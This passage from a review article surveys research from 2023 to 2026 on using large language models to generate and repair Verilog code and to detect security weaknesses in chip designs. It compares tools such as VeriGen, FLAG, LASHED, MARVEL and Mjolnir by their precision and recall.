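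*VeriGen* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) extended the earlier paper with newer commercial models and 164 more problems from HDLBits, a website for learning Verilog. On the original 17 problems, GPT-4 averaged about 0.53, GPT-3.5-turbo 0.41, the fine-tuned CodeGen-16B 0.40 and Google's PaLM 2 0.30. According to the abstract, the fine-tuned model was 1.1% ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo, so the two were about level. GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose considerably when the team told it to act as a Verilog autocomplete engine, so slightly different instructions might have changed the order.

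On the HDLBits problems, the fine-tuned model did best on multiplexers, circuits that select one of several inputs. GPT-3.5-turbo did best on the simplest exercises. The fine-tuned model, GPT-3.5-turbo and PaLM 2 all failed to write a working version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours.

The paper recommends adding textbooks to the training data, but the evidence is mixed. A smaller model trained only on textbooks scored 0.077 on the basic problems, compared with 0.547 for one trained on GitHub code and 0.548 for one trained on both. The textbooks helped more when prompts were short, improving results by about 10%.

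A stronger argument for such a model is that a company can run it on its own computers. Thakur and colleagues noted that OpenAI had withdrawn code-davinci-002, the best model in Ahmad's repair study. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat that part of the study, but the fine-tuned models are still available to download.

Both papers by Thakur tested whether the code compiled and worked, but not whether it was secure. The filters on the GitHub data removed only duplicates, very large files and files without a Verilog module, so insecure designs could have remained in the training set.

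### Verilog generation and repair in 2025 and 2026

LLMs now solve most exercises like those in Thakur's papers. A common test is *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023), built from 156 HDLBits problems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached 98.1% on this test with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a general model released in December 2025. They gave the model reference material on Verilog, checked the problem descriptions for gaps and let it correct its code after simulation. Without this help, it produced 17 faulty designs, compared with 89 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

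Zhang and colleagues examined 306 faulty designs from five models. Models with more parameters or special training made fewer mistakes in the language itself, and most of the errors came from misreading the specification. Some errors came from flaws in the specifications themselves. For example, one required a circuit to detect any change in a signal but later mentioned only changes from 0 to 1.

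Small models remain much weaker. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026), Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues tested three open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on 50 tasks. Even with automatic correction, only 51.8% of the runs passed simulation.

High scores on HDLBits problems are also weak evidence that a model can work on a complete chip. *RTL-Repo* (2024) criticised earlier benchmarks for testing models on single, standalone modules, since real designs spread over many files that depend on each other. It tested VeriGen and other models on code from large projects.

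Later research on repair gives models less help than Ahmad's received. *Adding Context to LLM-Guided Verilog Repair* reports a 65.6% success rate without telling the model where the bug is or how to fix it. Its prompts can include simulation output, which a designer would normally have. *Investigating Automatic Bug Repair Using Large Language Models for Digital Hardware Design*, a thesis from the University of Calgary, also withholds the bug's type and location, and feeds the results of each attempt into the next. Both are therefore closer to what CirFix does.

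Peng, Cui and Jin (2026), in *VeriRepair*, cite Ahmad's study and argue that methods based on handwritten prompts do not generalize well to new bugs. Ahmad and his co-authors had noted the same weakness in their own paper. Peng and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 13,000 pairs of faulty and repaired designs, each with a written explanation of how to locate and fix the error. For each new bug, the system also gives the model similar repairs from a database.

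VeriRepair's first answer was correct in 76.6% of cases, and at least one of its first five answers was correct in 85.9%. To count as correct, a repair had to match the known fix or pass a formal check that it behaved identically to the correct design. This is a stricter test than the partial test benches in Ahmad's study. But the team had used an LLM to insert the bugs into working designs, following set patterns. Bugs that engineers make could be harder to repair, and the dataset's six bug categories do not include security.

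Two benchmarks from 2026 address these gaps. *HWE-Bench* contains 417 repair tasks from the history of six open-source hardware projects, including processors and security chips. An LLM agent has to work on the whole project. *HardSecBench* tests the security of generated code, which Thakur's papers left out. Its 924 tasks cover 76 CWEs in Verilog and in C for firmware, the software built into a device. Each task comes with a specification and a simulation setup, so researchers can test the generated code by running it.

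## Finding security flaws in chip designs, 2022 to 2025

In Ahmad's repair study, the team told the model where each bug was. Designers rarely know this in advance. Ahmad co-wrote four papers on finding flaws while a design is still text. Each method gives a person a list of warnings to review, so two measures matter: precision, the share of warnings that are real problems, and recall, the share of all real problems that the method finds. False warnings waste the reviewer's time, and missed flaws remain in the chip. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real design.

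### Scanners for five weaknesses

In *Don't CWEAT It*, Ahmad and colleagues first tried existing tools on small Verilog modules with seven planted weaknesses. A commercial linter with its default rules found none of them, and the open-source tool Verilator found one. The team had to work out which of the linter's 936 optional rules concerned security. They added seven of these rules and ran the linter on the Hack@DAC 2021 contest chip. It raised 597 warnings, only 19 of them from the added rules.

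The team then sorted the 96 hardware CWEs by what someone would need to detect them. They judged that a tool could detect 11 from the code alone. Another 16 had no general pattern and needed a human expert. The team wrote scanners for five of the 11:

- CWE-1234: a condition that lets debug mode override a lock
- CWE-1271: a security register with no defined value after a reset
- CWE-1245: a faulty state machine, such as one with a state it can never reach or never leave
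- CWE-1280: code that reads a value before updating it, which could mean that access comes before the permission check
- CWE-1262: a register that software can write without a check, or a group of registers with inconsistent checks

Three of the scanners recognise security assets by words in their names, such as "lock" and "access". These word lists need exclusions because "lock" also occurs in "block". On the contest chip, the CWE-1271 scanner first raised 66 warnings, of which the team confirmed two. After the team adjusted the words, the scanner raised 18 warnings, of which they confirmed six, but it no longer flagged one real weakness.

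The five scanners raised 180 warnings across 11 open-source designs. The team reviewed the 144 that came from SoCs, confirmed 35 (24%), rejected 90 and could not decide on 19. On the contest chip, they confirmed 11 of 53 warnings, and all 12 about CWE-1280 were false. Each scan took less than a second, so a designer could run the scanners after every edit.

One confirmed flaw was in a group of registers that lock other registers. One control bit protected the first register in the group, while a different bit protected the rest. In a simulation where the two bits had different values, the team overwrote the first register as an untrusted user. This exposed registers in the chip's encryption and hashing modules to changes.

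The scanners find only patterns that someone has already written down, so a design without warnings may still be insecure. Each new weakness also needs its own scanner.

### Comparing each line with a model's version

In *FLAG*, Ahmad, Tan and colleagues (2023) replaced these rules with an LLM. They assumed that most lines in a file reflect what the programmer intended, so a line that differs from what a model would write there is worth checking. For each line in the file, the tool gives the model up to 50 preceding lines, and in some runs up to 50 following ones, and asks it to generate that line.

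The tool then counts how many characters it would have to add, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. With this edit distance as *d* and the number of lines since the last comment as *c*, the main rule flags a line if:

```
d > 0  and  (d ≤ 20  or  0 < c < 10)
```

If the model reproduces the line exactly, *d* is zero and the tool does not flag the line. The upper limit of 20 exists because a buggy line usually resembles its correction, while a very different line may mean that the model generated something unrelated. The limit does not apply near a comment, because the team expected the comment to give the model more information about the code's purpose. Other filters ignore differences in spacing, lines with only a keyword and, where confidence data is available, low-confidence suggestions.

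For the key register from the first section, the original line and a possible suggestion would be:

```verilog
if (write && (!lock || debug_mode))   // original
if (write && !lock)                   // suggestion
```

The edit distance is 16, so the tool would flag the line, but only if the model suggests the safe version. In the team's tests, the tool flagged a register with the same type of flaw in only one of four runs.

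They tested the method on 121 known bugs: 43 in C, 34 in Python and 44 in Verilog. The Verilog bugs included the ten security bugs from Ahmad's repair study. The table shows the results with all filters on.

| Model and input | Bugs found (of 121) | Lines falsely flagged | Verilog security bugs found (of 10) | Lines falsely flagged in those files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, preceding lines | 76 | 12.1% | 7 | 20.6% |
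| code-davinci-002, lines on both sides | 78 | 14.1% | 7 | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no instruction | 90 | 18.1% | 8 | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, told to complete the next line | 77 | 17.2% | 6 | 31.8% |

According to the abstract, FLAG can identify 101 of the bugs and reduces the search to 12–17% of the code, but no single run did both. The 101 bugs include every one that at least one of the four runs found, and combining the runs would mean reading more lines than any one of them flagged.

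The false alarms are a serious problem for hardware security. The files with the Verilog security bugs averaged 249 lines, so the run that found eight of the ten bugs also flagged about 80 harmless lines per file. Large files caused other problems too. The runs found between two and four of eight real vulnerabilities in C libraries, and a file with thousands of lines could take about an hour.

For 11 bugs, eight of them functional bugs in Verilog, both models generated the exact faulty line in every run. The method cannot find a mistake that the model would make itself, and the Copilot study had shown that such mistakes are common. But it works on unfinished code in any language the model can write, without tests or security rules. These results are from 2023, and a journal accepted a version of the paper in 2025.

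### Combining a model with linters and formal tools

FLAG can show that a line is unusual, but not that it is insecure. In LASHED, Ahmad and colleagues therefore put a conventional tool between two uses of an LLM:

1. The LLM reads a module and names the security assets relevant to one CWE.
2. A linter or a formal verification tool checks how the code handles those assets.
3. The LLM discards the warnings it considers harmless and explains the others.

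One of their examples is the weak password check in the Hack@DAC 2021 chip, a case of CWE-1191, improper access control on a debug interface. The faulty line is:

```verilog
pass_data = { {60{8'h00}}, data_d };
```

Here `data_d` is the 32 bits that the user supplies, and the braces put the zeros in front of them.

The team gave GPT-4o mini the code and MITRE's description of the weakness, and asked which signals control access. The model listed `pass_data` and `data_d`, along with some unrelated signals. The linter looked for suspicious assignments, such as those with mismatched widths or values joined from several parts, and reported this line because it involved one of the listed signals. The model then classified the line as insecure.

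Its explanation was less convincing. The excerpt in the paper mentions the added zeros but attributes the danger to an attacker sending "malicious data", and does not mention that the password is short enough to guess. A designer could find the flaw from this warning, but would have to work out the actual attack.

For three of the five CWEs, LASHED uses assertions instead of a linter. The LLM supplies the names of the signals and the conditions, and the software puts them into a template. For the key register, the rule that `key` must not change while `lock` is on would become:

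```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) lock |=> $stable(key));
```

The formal tool would disprove this assertion for the faulty register. But a disproved assertion only shows a flaw if the design was supposed to satisfy it. If the model misidentifies an ordinary register as a lock, the tool can correctly disprove an assertion that doesn't apply to that register.

The team used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to search four open-source SoCs for five CWEs. They compared four prompts: a basic one, one with a worked example of the weakness, one with an instruction for the model to reconsider its warnings, and one with both additions. The 160 runs cost $35 in total.

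| Weakness | Tool | Flagged | Judged plausible | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1191, access to the debug interface | Linter | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| CWE-1231, lock bits that can change | Assertions | 53 | 15 | 28% |
| CWE-1233, missing lock protection | Assertions | 414 | 188 | 45% |
| CWE-1244, unsafe debug access level | Assertions | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| CWE-1300, leaks through side channels | Linter | 23 | 21 | 91% |
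| All | | 545 | 277 | 51% |

The 277 plausible flags include repeats, because the team searched each chip for each weakness eight times, with different models and prompts, and could count the same flaw each time. The overall precision depends mostly on CWE-1233, which produced three quarters of the flags.

The low result for CWE-1231 came mainly from the first step, where the models repeatedly misidentified control and status registers as locks. These errors were the main reason precision fell to 10% on one of the chips, VeeRwolf. Precision was 50% on OpenTitan, the largest design.

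Asking the model to think again cut the false alarms from 103 to 55, but also cut the plausible finds from 80 to 54. The worked example struck a better balance, reducing the false alarms to 69 and losing only four plausible finds. With both additions, there were 41 false alarms and 67 plausible finds.

The paper's headline precision of 87.5% comes from GPT-4o with both additions, where 35 of 40 flags were plausible. With the same prompt, 32 of GPT-4o mini's 68 flags were plausible. The team chose the GPT-4o combination as the best of eight after seeing the results, so precision on a new chip could well be lower.

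The researchers judged all the flags manually and acknowledged that they could have made mistakes, though each flag came with a linter warning or a disproved assertion they could check. They could not calculate recall, so the 35 finds do not show how many flaws a designer would miss by relying on LASHED.

### Agents that choose their own tools

LASHED always follows the same three steps, and a person chooses the weakness in advance. *MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of these decisions to LLMs. Collini and Ahmad contributed equally to it, according to a footnote, although Collini is listed first.

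A supervising agent reads the chip's documentation and code, and works out what each part must protect. It then gives tasks to six other agents, which use different methods:

- running a linter, after choosing from its 1,255 rules
- writing assertions and checking them with a formal tool
- comparing the code with MITRE's description and examples of a relevant CWE
- running the chip's existing tests in simulation
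- searching for lines that resemble a bug already found
- grouping similar assignments and examining those that fit no group

The supervisor can call the agents in any order, repeat a failed task and combine their results before it writes a report. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the supervisor was GPT-4.1, and the other agents used smaller OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude models.

The team tested MARVEL on 12 parts of a chip, a version of OpenTitan with planted flaws that was used in the finals of the Hack@DATE 2025 contest. The supervisor derived 109 security objectives, of which 104 were valid. MARVEL reported 48 security issues, and the team confirmed 20 (41.7%). MARVEL also gave the right location for 11 of those 20. Each part took between 6 and 23 minutes, and a run cost at most $2.

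In most of the 28 false reports, the agents described a problem that did not exist. More tools did not always help. The linter agent contributed to 11 reports, nine of them false, and the assertion agent often wrote valid code that did not express the intended security objective.

The supervisor also missed flaws that its own agents could have found. In OpenTitan's cryptographic coprocessor, for example, a signal for wiping secrets from memory was not connected. The linter agent or the CWE agent could easily have caught this, but the supervisor did not run either on that file. A person using LASHED would at least know which checks had run on which module.

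### Detection with newer tools and models

Researchers have also improved scanners that do not use LLMs. In *CWEEP*, Kwan and Tan (2026) rebuilt the five scanners from *Don't CWEAT It*, which Tan had co-written, and extended them to cover 14 CWEs. They judged 31 of 51 warnings correct (61%) on the 2021 contest chip and 17 of 33 (52%) on the 2018 contest chip. They report the original scanners' precision on the 2021 chip as 17.5%, but the published counts, 11 of 53, give 21%. The two teams also judged warnings differently, as only the first left some undecided.

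Kwan and Tan checked separately whether the suspicious pattern in each warning was real and whether the signal was a security asset. On the 2021 chip, the pattern was real in 84% of cases, but the signal was an asset in only 76%. Signal names are thus a weak guide to what matters in a design. LASHED instead used an LLM to identify the assets, which also named too many signals.

Other groups have divided the work in a similar way. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-4o proposes possible weaknesses and security properties, and conventional chip-design tools check them. The method found disabled protection in encryption hardware and a path by which secret keys could reach a register that software can read. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a model recognised known CWEs and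 relevant assets but also reported flaws in modules that had none.

Some researchers instead train a model specifically to detect vulnerabilities. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a classifier called VeriCWEty identifies them with 89% precision and locates them with 96% accuracy.

*AttackonCTF* tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on versions of OpenTitan with 50 planted vulnerabilities in 26 modules. Because the flaws are known, the benchmark can measure recall, the share of them that a detector finds. A detector's score includes both recall and the share of its reports that are correct.

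The strongest evidence that agents can find unknown flaws comes from *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), which examines roots of trust, the components that check whether a computer is starting with authorised software. Their system gives its agents a description of what each project must protect and which unusual code is intentional. Some agents search the files for flaws, another tries to reject their findings, and another writes tests to reproduce those that remain.

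Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs across six collections of firmware and RTL code. Their confirmation is firmer evidence than the authors' own judgements in the LASHED paper. However, 37 of the bugs were in one firmware collection, and the other 27 came from firmware and RTL combined.

MacDonald and colleagues also measured precision and recall on firmware from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Maintainers who judged the findings blind confirmed 83% to 100% of them, depending on the model. On a separate set of 34 known bugs, the system found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17, or half, with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. These rates may not hold for Verilog.

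The system still has the trade-off that Ahmad and colleagues saw when they asked a model to think again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the searching agents found 18 of the 34 known bugs, but the reviewing stages wrongly dismissed eight of those 18. Results also varied between runs. In five repeated scans with that model, 16 of 25 issues appeared only once.
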